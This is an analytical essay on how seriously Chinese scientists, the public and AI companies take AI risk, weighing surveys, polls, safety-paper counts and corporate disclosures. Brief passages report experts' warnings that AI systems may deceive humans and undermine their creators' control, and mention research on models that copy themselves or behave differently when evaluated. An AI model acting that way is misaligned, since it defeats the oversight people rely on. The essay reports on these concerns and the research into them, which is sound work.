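In July 2025 Yao and Xue signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with foreign scientists at the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The other signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun. The signers wrote that evidence was growing that advanced future systems might deceive humans and escape control. They asked frontier developers for assurances of safety, and called for red lines that outsiders can verify and for investment in AI that is safe by design.

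Earlier statements in the series described the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai signers wrote that some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, sees a growing consensus among leading experts. That may be right, but organisers of such meetings tend to invite people who already care about the subject, so the signatures are weak evidence of what researchers who did not attend think.

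CnAISDA is better evidence of its founders' sincerity than a signed statement, because building an organisation takes years and signing takes a minute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and traces CnAISDA's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. In 2023, Chinese experts took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the extinction statement, and both steps helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in Beijing. After Britain and the United States created their safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts developed a body that could talk to them. They launched CnAISDA in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit, with Fu, Yao and Xue among its leading figures. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

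The government probably had different reasons for backing the association. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English one. One of its members, an industrial research centre under MIIT, had little connection with AI and may be there to represent industry. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, became the first official to publicly confirm that the institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support.

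AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the leadership as an all-star team with limited resources. Lee likewise judges that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Its members can be sincere about catastrophic risk and still lose most policy arguments.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

Collections of warnings about AI leave out researchers who doubt the danger, and few people give speeches about a problem they consider remote. Much of the Chinese scepticism that does appear concerns technology and timing. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments against treating these models as the path to general AI. A scientist who accepts such arguments has less reason to fear the next language model, but may still fear the technology that replaces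 it.

The Chinese think-tank report also gave timing as its reason for ranking loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it considered loss of control over AGI unlikely in the near term. Even Huang, who takes the danger seriously, has long predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045. Gao Wen played down the risk more bluntly by saying that "development is paramount", but that was an opinion about policy. Doubts about timing are also less stable than doubts about principle, because a surprising new model can remove them within months.

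### Two surveys with very different answers

No representative survey of Chinese AI researchers appears to exist. The two closest substitutes have headline figures of 68 percent and 3 percent, in large part because their questions differed.

The higher figure comes from *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), a survey by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation that Zeng Yi founded. "Strong AI" meant systems that match or surpass humans in every respect. The researchers published an online questionnaire, shared it through WeChat and collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021. Roughly 300 respondents, about 29 percent, were AI scholars or developers. The rest worked in other sciences, the humanities or unrelated jobs. Anyone who saw the link could take part, so the sample was self-selected. The responses were also collected more than a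 year before ChatGPT was released.

Of all respondents, 68 percent said that strong AI would pose an existential risk, and 77 percent said that people should develop it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both opinions (68 plus 77, minus 100). AI specialists were less likely than the others to see an existential risk, so the share of specialists who saw one was below 68 percent.

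The figure was 72 percent among respondents with academic honours, such as fellows of the main Chinese computing societies. But only about 60 respondents had such honours, so the difference from the whole sample amounts to two people.

In Zeng and Sun's survey, the most popular single choice of date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". In their summary, they write that around 90 percent of participants believe "after 2120 would be even more promising" for strong AI. Their detailed results show that this figure, 89 percent, is a running total of everyone who chose "after 2120" or any earlier date. It is the share who gave any date at all, not the share who expected to wait a century.

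The same mistake spoils a comparison with foreign experts. Zeng and Sun compare their figure with an earlier survey, in which AI scholars gave a date of about 2109, and conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later. But the last option on Zeng and Sun's list is open-ended, so a running total that includes it doesn't correspond to any year.

The lower figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They ran their survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a large preprint site. They analysed 4,260 answers, or 4.3 percent of the invitations. The response rate they report is 7.6 percent, which counts every survey that someone started.

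About 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. Because this question measures priorities, a researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity but worries more about disinformation would not be among the 3 percent. Zeng and Sun instead asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, without mentioning probability or time, so a person who thinks the chance is tiny but real could reasonably say yes.

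The London survey also doesn't separate the answers from China. Of the 3,765 people who named their country of work, about 300, or 8 percent, worked there. If they worried about existential risk as often as everyone else, about ten of them would be worried, too few for any useful breakdown. The survey was only in English, so it probably favoured researchers with strong ties to the international community. Its country figures also count Chinese scientists who work in California as part of the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* is a poll of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, who are at an earlier stage of their careers, so it can't show what working researchers think.

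### How silence can distort a survey

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but a pollster usually can't tell whether they do. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 Chinese AI researchers to take a survey, 150 answer, and 90 of those (60 percent) are worried about catastrophic risk. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the other 850 are worried, to 94 percent, if all of them are.

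The margin of error that newspapers report would be about 8 percentage points either way for 150 answers. It covers only chance variation in a random sample, not any difference between the researchers who answered and the 850 who didn't. The two extremes are very unlikely, but a moderate difference is enough to overturn the result. If the researchers who didn't answer were half as likely to be worried as those who did, 255 of them would be worried. Adding the 90 who answered that they were worried makes 345 in 1,000, about a third rather than the reported majority.

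The gap between the lowest and highest possible figures equals the share of people who did not answer. It is 85 percentage points in this example and almost 96 for the London survey. Nobody can calculate it for the survey on strong AI, because nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

People's opinions affect whether they answer a survey. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey that asked for the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad. Half of those who answered put it at 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the viewpoint of people who expect doom. If many sceptics also declined, the published figure was too high.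 A questionnaire worded as if extinction were science fiction could instead put off researchers who worry about it.

A better survey would draw a random sample from a list of authors at Chinese institutions, contact them in Chinese, and guarantee anonymity in a way they trust. It would also make a further effort to reach a small random sample of those who did not reply, to find out whether their views differ. Questions about likelihood, timing and policy would need to be separate, because the scientists' speeches show that people who agree about one can disagree about the others.

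### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gave an average of nearly 15 new papers a month over the previous six months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) put the count at about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

Concordia counts technical papers on the safety of frontier models, which leaves out essays on ethics and law. Its examples in 2024 included methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, studies of misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. The count depends on how many of a paper's authors must work in China and whether research on ordinary reliability is included. Looser criteria could raise the total considerably, so the trend is more informative than the total, provided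 the criteria have stayed the same. The rise from 36 to 57 compares two single months. It fits the longer trend, but without the total number of Chinese AI papers, it doesn't show that safety makes up a larger share of the field.

Most Chinese AI safety research takes place at universities. Concordia identified 28 key research groups in 2026, up from 11 in 2024, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast based on a two-week visit, contrasts this with the United States, where small non-profit organisations with a wealthy patron could spend a decade on an unpopular idea. China has no comparable sector, and its safety researchers are mostly professors and students with ordinary academic careers.

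Little is known about who pays for the research. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, said that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". EconoTimes gives no figure for what independent groups receive, and their funding can't be worked out from the paper count. Figures on Chinese philanthropy can't confirm Corvino's claim either, because no published category isolates AI safety. Donors gave social organisations and Red Cross bodies 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. There are also legal obstacles to foreign funding. A foreign non-profit organisation must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account.

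This arrangement makes papers weaker evidence of what researchers believe. A professor who doesn't fear catastrophe can still publish on AI safety because journals and conferences want such papers, because a foreign result is easy to extend, or because companies need models that behave reliably. A young researcher who does fear catastrophe may be unable to find a job working on it, and so publish no papers about it.

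The podcast's host asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the probability of doom. The professor said no, asked whether Americans really did that, and called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI, "too political". The host had promised anonymity, so nobody can check the exchange, but it is a plausible picture of a field in which people treat safety as a research topic and leave forecasting to others.

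The topics of the papers are better evidence of what researchers think than the number of papers. Chinese teams have tested whether models can copy themselves and whether models behave differently when they notice they are being evaluated. A team that runs such experiments at least thinks these behaviors are worth checking for, although it may also be following Western groups that published similar work.

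Huang and Zhou show that a researcher's public statements about AI risk can be a poor guide to his laboratory's output of safety research. Huang has written about machines that surpass humans since 2015, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that his laboratory, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou began to speak publicly about safety more recently, and his laboratory does some of the best work in China on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Ranking the two by safety papers would make Zhou look far more concerned than Huang, but part of the difference may come from their laboratories' different purposes.

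## Reading polls of the Chinese public

Pollsters have surveyed far more members of the Chinese public than Chinese scientists about AI, and the results from the public are more consistent. In repeated international comparisons, people in China are among the most positive in the world about AI, and Americans are among the least positive. The contrast is probably real, but its size depends on the question asked. Many people who are positive about AI also worry about it and want the government to regulate it, and some would like a pause.

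Readers can avoid most mistakes by checking, in order, who answered, what exactly the pollster asked, what the answer is being compared with, and whether people could speak freely.

Almost all the polls that include China are run online, so they leave out adults who are offline. In S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026), 89 percent of online adults in China reported using AI tools in the past year, nearly double the share in 2024. If a fifth of adults were offline and never used AI, the share among all adults would be about 71 percent.

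Wording can matter even more. In a Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022, 82 percent of Americans supported regulating AI. Two months later, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55 percent were in favor. Public opinion probably didn't shift that much in two months.

Comparing China with the United States, as is usual, also makes China look more unusual than it is. Americans are near the bottom of most international rankings of enthusiasm for AI, so almost any other country looks enthusiastic by comparison. The fourth check, whether people could speak freely, is the hardest because a dishonest answer looks the same as an honest one.

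### The international polls

The most quoted figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people every year whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2025, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with under 45 percent of Americans and 59 percent of respondents worldwide. These results appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University's HAI institute. The Chinese figure has risen by 9 points since 2022.

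It is unclear how many people in China answered the Ipsos survey. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025, but Stanford HAI says in a footnote that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data and may not have published them itself. China seems to be a 31st country, because a chart from the same survey covers 30 countries without it. That chart shows trust in governments to regulate AI, so the series has no Chinese figure for the question most directly about the government.

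The question is also narrower than most headlines about it. A respondent asked about "products and services" probably thinks of a translation app or a chatbot. That respondent can agree that these do more good than harm and still expect a future system to be a disaster.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The accounting firm KPMG helped pay for the study, and researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it independently. They did the fieldwork between November 2024 and January 2025, according to CSR Egypt. Human Resources Online describes the samples as nationally representative by age, gender and region, but Stanford HAI warns that online surveys like this one can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

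*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that 69 percent of people in China in this survey thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In a short summary of the Chinese results by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 10 percent thought the risks were greater. The remaining 21 percent or so presumably considered the two equal or had no opinion. The summary also reports that 69 percent consider current safeguards sufficient, which is easy to confuse with the 69 percent who thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

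The other answers in the two-page summary are more mixed. Among the Chinese respondents, 68 percent were willing to trust AI and 92 percent accepted or approved of it, but 67 percent were concerned about negative outcomes and 51 percent had experienced or seen some. A journalist could use these answers to write an accurate story about either Chinese confidence or Chinese anxiety.

The public relations firm Edelman reported the widest gap. In its late 2025 poll of five countries, 87 percent of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

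| Poll | Fieldwork | What people judged | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March–April 2025 | Whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | Whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman | Late 2025 | Whether they trust AI | 87% | 32% |

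The three polls measure different opinions, so averaging their Chinese figures does not show that about 80 percent of people in China are optimistic about AI. Trust differs from a judgement about benefits, since people can trust a tool to work and dislike what it does to society. "Drawbacks" is a milder word than "risks", which may partly explain why the Ipsos figure is higher. The dates differ too, but the change of question alone could explain the apparent jump in optimism over time. Only the direction of the gap between the countries is common to all three.

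### Making people choose

People in some countries tend to give higher ratings than people elsewhere, regardless of the subject. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found this tendency in China and designed their main question to avoid its effects. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, through a commercial online panel with quotas for age, gender and education.

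Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either the government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The computer combined these features at random. Respondents had to pick one proposal from each pair, so even someone who liked every proposal had to reject half of them. If respondents picked safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the aim must be the cause, because the other features balance out.

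Across the seven countries, the safety aim raised a proposal's chance of being picked by about 12 percentage points. In China the effect was also positive but small, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7 percent of the time. Without the weights that correct the sample for age, gender and education, the Chinese result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The Chinese public seems to lean slightly towards safety, but less than people in Britain, Germany or the United States.

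Of the seven national groups, Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government rules over company rules, and they were the only group to prefer national regulation to international regulation. This is discouraging for advocates of an international agreement, but the proposals did not mention the United States or a slowdown. Someone who wants Beijing to write the rules for AI in Chinese workplaces might still support a treaty on frontier models.

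China's ranking on support for AI regulation can easily change from poll to poll. On Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale, China had the highest average support, 5.59, although Britain's 5.54 was practically the same. In the Melbourne survey, however, 63 percent of people in China thought regulation was necessary, below the worldwide figure of 70 percent. One possible reason is that people who are satisfied with existing rules take a question about the need for regulation to mean more regulation. In China, 69 percent considered existing safeguards sufficient, while 43 percent worldwide thought current laws were adequate.

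### Students at two elite universities

International polls contain little about catastrophic risk. The most detailed Chinese evidence comes from a survey of students that Nick Corvino and Boshen Li published through the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. In April 2024 they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. They recruited through the "Treeholes", online forums open only to current students of each university, and paid respondents 3 to 20 yuan. They checked each respondent's university and internet address to exclude outsiders.

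The respondents chose to take part, and students at China's two most prestigious universities are unlike the general public. Their views matter mainly because many will go on to influential jobs.

The survey's figures are best taken from the body of the article, because the summary at the top is missing some digits. The summary puts support for government regulation at 31 percent instead of 85.3, and the share who think AI won't be safe without cooperation at 7 percent instead of 60.7. Apparently it includes only the last digits of "85.31" and "60.7".

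| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6% | 8.7% |
| Development of large-scale AI should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
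| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |

At least 15 percent of the students must have both expected AI to do more good than harm and wanted a pause, since the shares holding each view (80 and 35 percent) add up to 115 percent. Twice as many students supported a pause as believed AI could threaten humanity, so many who supported it probably had other reasons, such as concerns about jobs or privacy.

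Americans were more supportive of a pause. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 58 to 61 percent supported one, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities estimated 51 percent. But these pollsters questioned adults of all ages soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter had publicized the idea. Corvino and Li questioned students a year later, when the proposal for a six-month pause was no longer new and nobody had adopted it.

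The other Chinese figures on a pause come from the Center for Long-term AI, which also ran the survey on strong AI. Of its Chinese respondents, 27.4 percent wanted developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for half a year or longer, while only 5.65 percent wanted every kind of large-model research to stop for six months. If these were alternative answers to a single question, about 33 percent wanted some kind of pause, almost the same as among the students. If respondents could choose both, the total could be as low as 27.4 percent. In either case a minority supported a pause, while 90.8 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. The framework was easier to support because its restrictions were not specified.

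Corvino and Li asked Chinese students a question borrowed from a Rethink Priorities poll of Americans, about how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on them. Among the students, 49 percent worried little or not at all, compared with 72 percent of the Americans, even though the students expected more good than harm from AI.

Students could disagree with the statement on cooperation for two reasons. Some presumably thought that cooperation would make AI safe. Others may have thought that AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation, and they would also have had to disagree that AI "will be developed safely". The 60.7 percent is therefore an upper estimate of the share who saw cooperation as the solution. The question also didn't mention limits, inspections or any other drawback of cooperating, so the figure doesn't measure how many students would accept a particular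 agreement, though it is often taken as support for a deal with the United States.

### Last on one list and near the top of another

The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, last among the likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two lists could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether Chinese students fear the danger or dismiss it.

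The two results are compatible, because a ranking shows only how an item compares with the others on the list. Suppose a student thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction this century and nuclear war has a 3 percent chance, with the other dangers in between. That student would rank AI last on the first list. The second list compares existential risk from AI with problems like misinformation, inequality and biased algorithms. These are much more likely but would not cause extinction, so the same student could reasonably rank existential risk first.

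The questions also differed in that the first was about which causes were most likely and the second about which risks were most concerning, and people can be very concerned about something unlikely. Neither list shows how large the students thought the danger was. The share who agreed that AI could threaten the human race, 17 percent, is better evidence of that.

The scoring also makes a small difference on the second list. If every place on a student's list earns points, existential risk falls from second to third, behind misinformation. This would happen if the idea divides students, with some ranking it first and many others ranking it near the bottom. AI's last place on the first list isn't unique to China, since American adults also ranked it last in a nearly identical question from Rethink Priorities.

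### When people hide their views

Preference falsification means giving a pollster an answer that seems safe or expected instead of one's real view. Corvino and Li were aware of the problem. They didn't ask for names, but students had to submit a WeChat ID to receive payment, and the authorities can usually trace a WeChat account to its owner. They considered their questions apolitical, except those on government regulation and cooperation with the United States. On both topics, the majority gave the answer the Chinese government would prefer.

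Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold a view they might not admit to. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people think the government is pushing AI too fast. She randomly divides 1,000 people into two equal groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those three statements and a fourth, "The government is pushing AI too fast". Nobody says which statements are true, so a person who agrees with the fourth can count it without admitting to it.

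If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.2, the difference of 0.4 must come from the added statement, so about 40 percent of people agree with it. If only 15 percent agree when the researcher asks directly, around 25 percent seem to be hiding their opinion.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With realistic variation in people's answers, the margin of error on that 40 percent would be about 11 points either way, compared with about 2 points for the direct question. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all four statements apply, because answering "four" reveals that the sensitive one does. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

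Published list experiments in China concern support for the political system. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) tested four common measures of support in an online survey. On each measure, support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when they asked directly than in the list experiment. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that support for the Communist Party was above 90 percent when they asked directly, but between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the method.

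No one appears to have published a list experiment on Chinese attitudes to AI. Subtracting 25 points from every poll is too crude to be a correction, since saying that AI has drawbacks is much less dangerous than opposing the Party, but it is a useful stress test. It would reduce the Ipsos figure to about 60 percent and the Melbourne figure to 44, both still above the American ones. The students' support for regulation would fall to about 60 percent, still a majority. The share of students who think AI won't be safe without cooperation would fall to about 36 percent, no longer a majority. So China's lead in optimism would survive even if many respondents were hiding their views, but the evidence on cooperation might not.

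It is also less obvious which way pressure on respondents pushes their answers about AI than their answers about the Party. Officials promote the technology and warn that it must stay under human control, so hope and concern are both acceptable answers. Complaints about surveillance are riskier, yet surveillance and loss of privacy came first among the students' worries about AI. Many of them were apparently willing to give an awkward answer, at least when it was one item on a list and the government wasn't mentioned.

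### Why so many people in China are positive about AI

One explanation is that people in China see useful AI every day. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, chatbots that help patients avoid hospital queues, and assistants inside map and shopping apps. Most of the leading Chinese models are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people feel these benefits, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote.

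Familiarity alone, however, does not make people optimistic. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare two surveys of urban internet users by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of 4,000 people in July 2019 and one of 5,000 in July 2023. Contact with AI products increased over those four years, and by 2023 more than 80 percent of respondents had encountered facial recognition. But agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. (These are average scores, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 percent agreed.)

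Facial recognition may be less likely than other products to make people like AI, and helpful chatbots had only just appeared in 2023. The Ipsos figure rose between 2022 and 2025, so attitudes may have improved once chatbots spread. This explanation must depend on which products people use, because greater use in general went with less optimism.

Official promotion of AI probably contributes as well. In August 2025 the government set a goal for AI to penetrate more than 70 percent of society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. People also have fewer reasons to fear a technology if they rarely read about its harms. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, state media have compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, and China has no independent unions to take up the workers' cause.

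But Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, whose media Beijing's censors do not control, are also among the most optimistic countries in the Ipsos survey. Within China, worry about AI increased between 2019 and 2023 despite censorship. People also seem to adopt the government's enthusiasm for AI more readily than its caution. When the authorities warned of security risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that became a craze in 2026, people rushed to install it anyway, according to an essay by Zilan Qian in the magazine Asterisk.

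An experiment could measure the effect of official messages directly. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026), a study of who defines AI risk, describes one from April 2026 in which 635 Chinese adults each read an imitation social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including the government, scientists and AI companies, and participants reported their trust in AI before and after reading it. This design would show whether a government warning lowers trust more than the same warning from a scientist. But the post had 12 versions and only about 53 people saw each one, so small differences would be hard to detect.

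Some people may be relaxed about AI because they trust the state to step in. Parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable with AI toys because the government would not allow models to produce anything harmful. The polls fit this explanation fairly well. People in China are unusually satisfied with existing safeguards, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment they had the strongest preference for government rules. The explanation also fits other countries, since trust in the government to regulate AI is highest in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand and lowest in the United States. That series has no figure for China, which would have been a good test.

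If this explanation is right, Chinese optimism partly depends on the state's reputation for control, and a serious accident could damage it quickly. This optimism is also compatible with strict limits on AI, because the people who hold it already assume the government has imposed some.

Decades of growth are another possible explanation. The technology writer Afra Wang has described her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly over her flat. People with such memories associate new technology with a better life.

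People in other fast-growing countries are also optimistic, as we would expect if growth is the cause. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. China's figure, 68 percent, is 29 points above the average for advanced economies. The difference between the two groups of countries accounts for 18 of those points, so nearly two thirds of the gap needs no specifically Chinese explanation. Part of the gap may come from samples with too many educated city dwellers, although the researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education.

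The cultural explanation has the least evidence. An automatically generated summary of Lily Kuo's article in The Straits Times contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with Western visions of apocalypse. Such ideas may influence how people talk about AI, but culture changes slowly, and optimism in the Chinese surveys fell noticeably within four years. A Chinese tradition also can't explain why people in India and Nigeria are enthusiastic about AI.

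Qian argues that much of what pollsters record as enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in reforms of state enterprises. In Tiexi, a district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Meanwhile the southern coast grew rich, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people see every new opportunity as their last.

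Qian sees the same behaviour in the 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023 and in the retirees and office workers who queued in 2026 for engineers to install OpenClaw. Someone in that queue might well tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. That answer could reflect enthusiasm for AI or fear of missing out, and the usual poll questions do not distinguish between the two.

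The Academy's surveys offer some support. Agreement with "I am anxious about not keeping up with technological development" rose significantly between 2019 and 2023, while optimism fell. Anxiety was higher among people over 35, who are old enough to remember the layoffs or their effects, and among people without a degree. But older and less educated people might find new technology stressful anywhere. The fear is not unique to China either. Worldwide, half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

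Better polls could test Qian's argument. If the layoffs left a lasting fear, people in the northeast should be more anxious about AI than people of the same age and education on the southern coast, and just as eager to use it. Pollsters could also ask people whether they would prefer AI to develop more slowly if everyone else had to slow down too. People who are only afraid of falling behind might say yes, but those who welcome the technology would have little reason to.

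## Checking what Chinese AI companies do about safety

A company's conduct is usually better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than its statements are. Testing a model for weeks before launch costs money, as does leaving out an ability that customers would pay for, whereas telling a pollster, a regulator or a summit that AI needs care costs nothing. However, outsiders see only the conduct that the company makes public.

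Five questions cover most of what an outsider can check:

1. Which commitments has the company signed, and do they contain a deadline or a threshold that it could visibly miss?
2. Did it publish safety results for this particular model, and did they come out before the release?
3. Did anyone outside the company test the model, and who chose the tester?
4. Did the company hold anything back, such as a dangerous ability or the weights?
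5. What did it do when a model failed a test?

The later questions are harder to answer but tell more.

### The 857 releases

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases since 2021 "were accompanied by" a safety report from the developer. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, whose findings were less flattering than that wording suggests. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed the models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and could match a published safety result to 31 of them. Only nine of those results, or 1.1 percent of all releases, were available at or before launch. The other 22 were published after launch.

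SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some general safety material but no result for the model itself.

These figures measure publication rather than testing. Companies that offer a public chatbot in China must check its answers against the content rules, so some of the 813 models almost certainly went through unpublished tests. The total also averages about 95 releases per company, which suggests it includes many small or specialised versions. A company that published a thorough report on its best model and nothing on 19 smaller ones would score 5 percent. The count also begins before ChatGPT's release, when few developers anywhere published such reports. Counting only each company's strongest model in 2026 would be more useful and would probably give a higher share.

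SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent figure covers only Chinese companies, and nobody seems to have done the same count for American ones, so it doesn't measure how far behind China is. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers' safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly above everyone else. The lower group included Chinese companies but also the American companies Meta and xAI. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the failing companies were xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The three leading American developers do disclose more than Chinese companies, but nationality is a poor guide to how the other developers perform.

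### What the companies have promised

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't stay below it, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise to publish is easier to check than most, because outsiders can see whether a framework exists.

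AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance was uneven elsewhere too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Zhipu, the first Chinese signer, was sharing more about how it assesses risks.

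China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the state, organised the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up safety teams. The pledge has no risk threshold like the one in the Seoul commitments, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

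In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that uses thresholds to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone. But the laboratory can't impose the framework on other developers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to demand access to other companies' closed models before launch.

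According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), DeepSeek published a policy at the start of December 2026 on what it calls systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. DeepSeek was not one of the original signers of the Seoul commitments, but its policy is close to what they asked for, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to its conduct.

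### The changes of autumn 2026

Two of the changes Thorbecke describes concern outside testing. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a developer's document on a model's abilities, testing and safeguards) for its Hy4 model. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to examine the risk that people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Thorbecke doesn't name the assessors or report what they found, so for now the assessment is evidence that DeepSeek looked into the risk, but not that the risk is low.

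The other changes concern what companies hold back. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer block dangerous requests or ban the users who make them, so it has to act beforehand. It can leave out a dangerous ability, slow the release, or keep the weights to itself. Chinese companies did all three within a few months.

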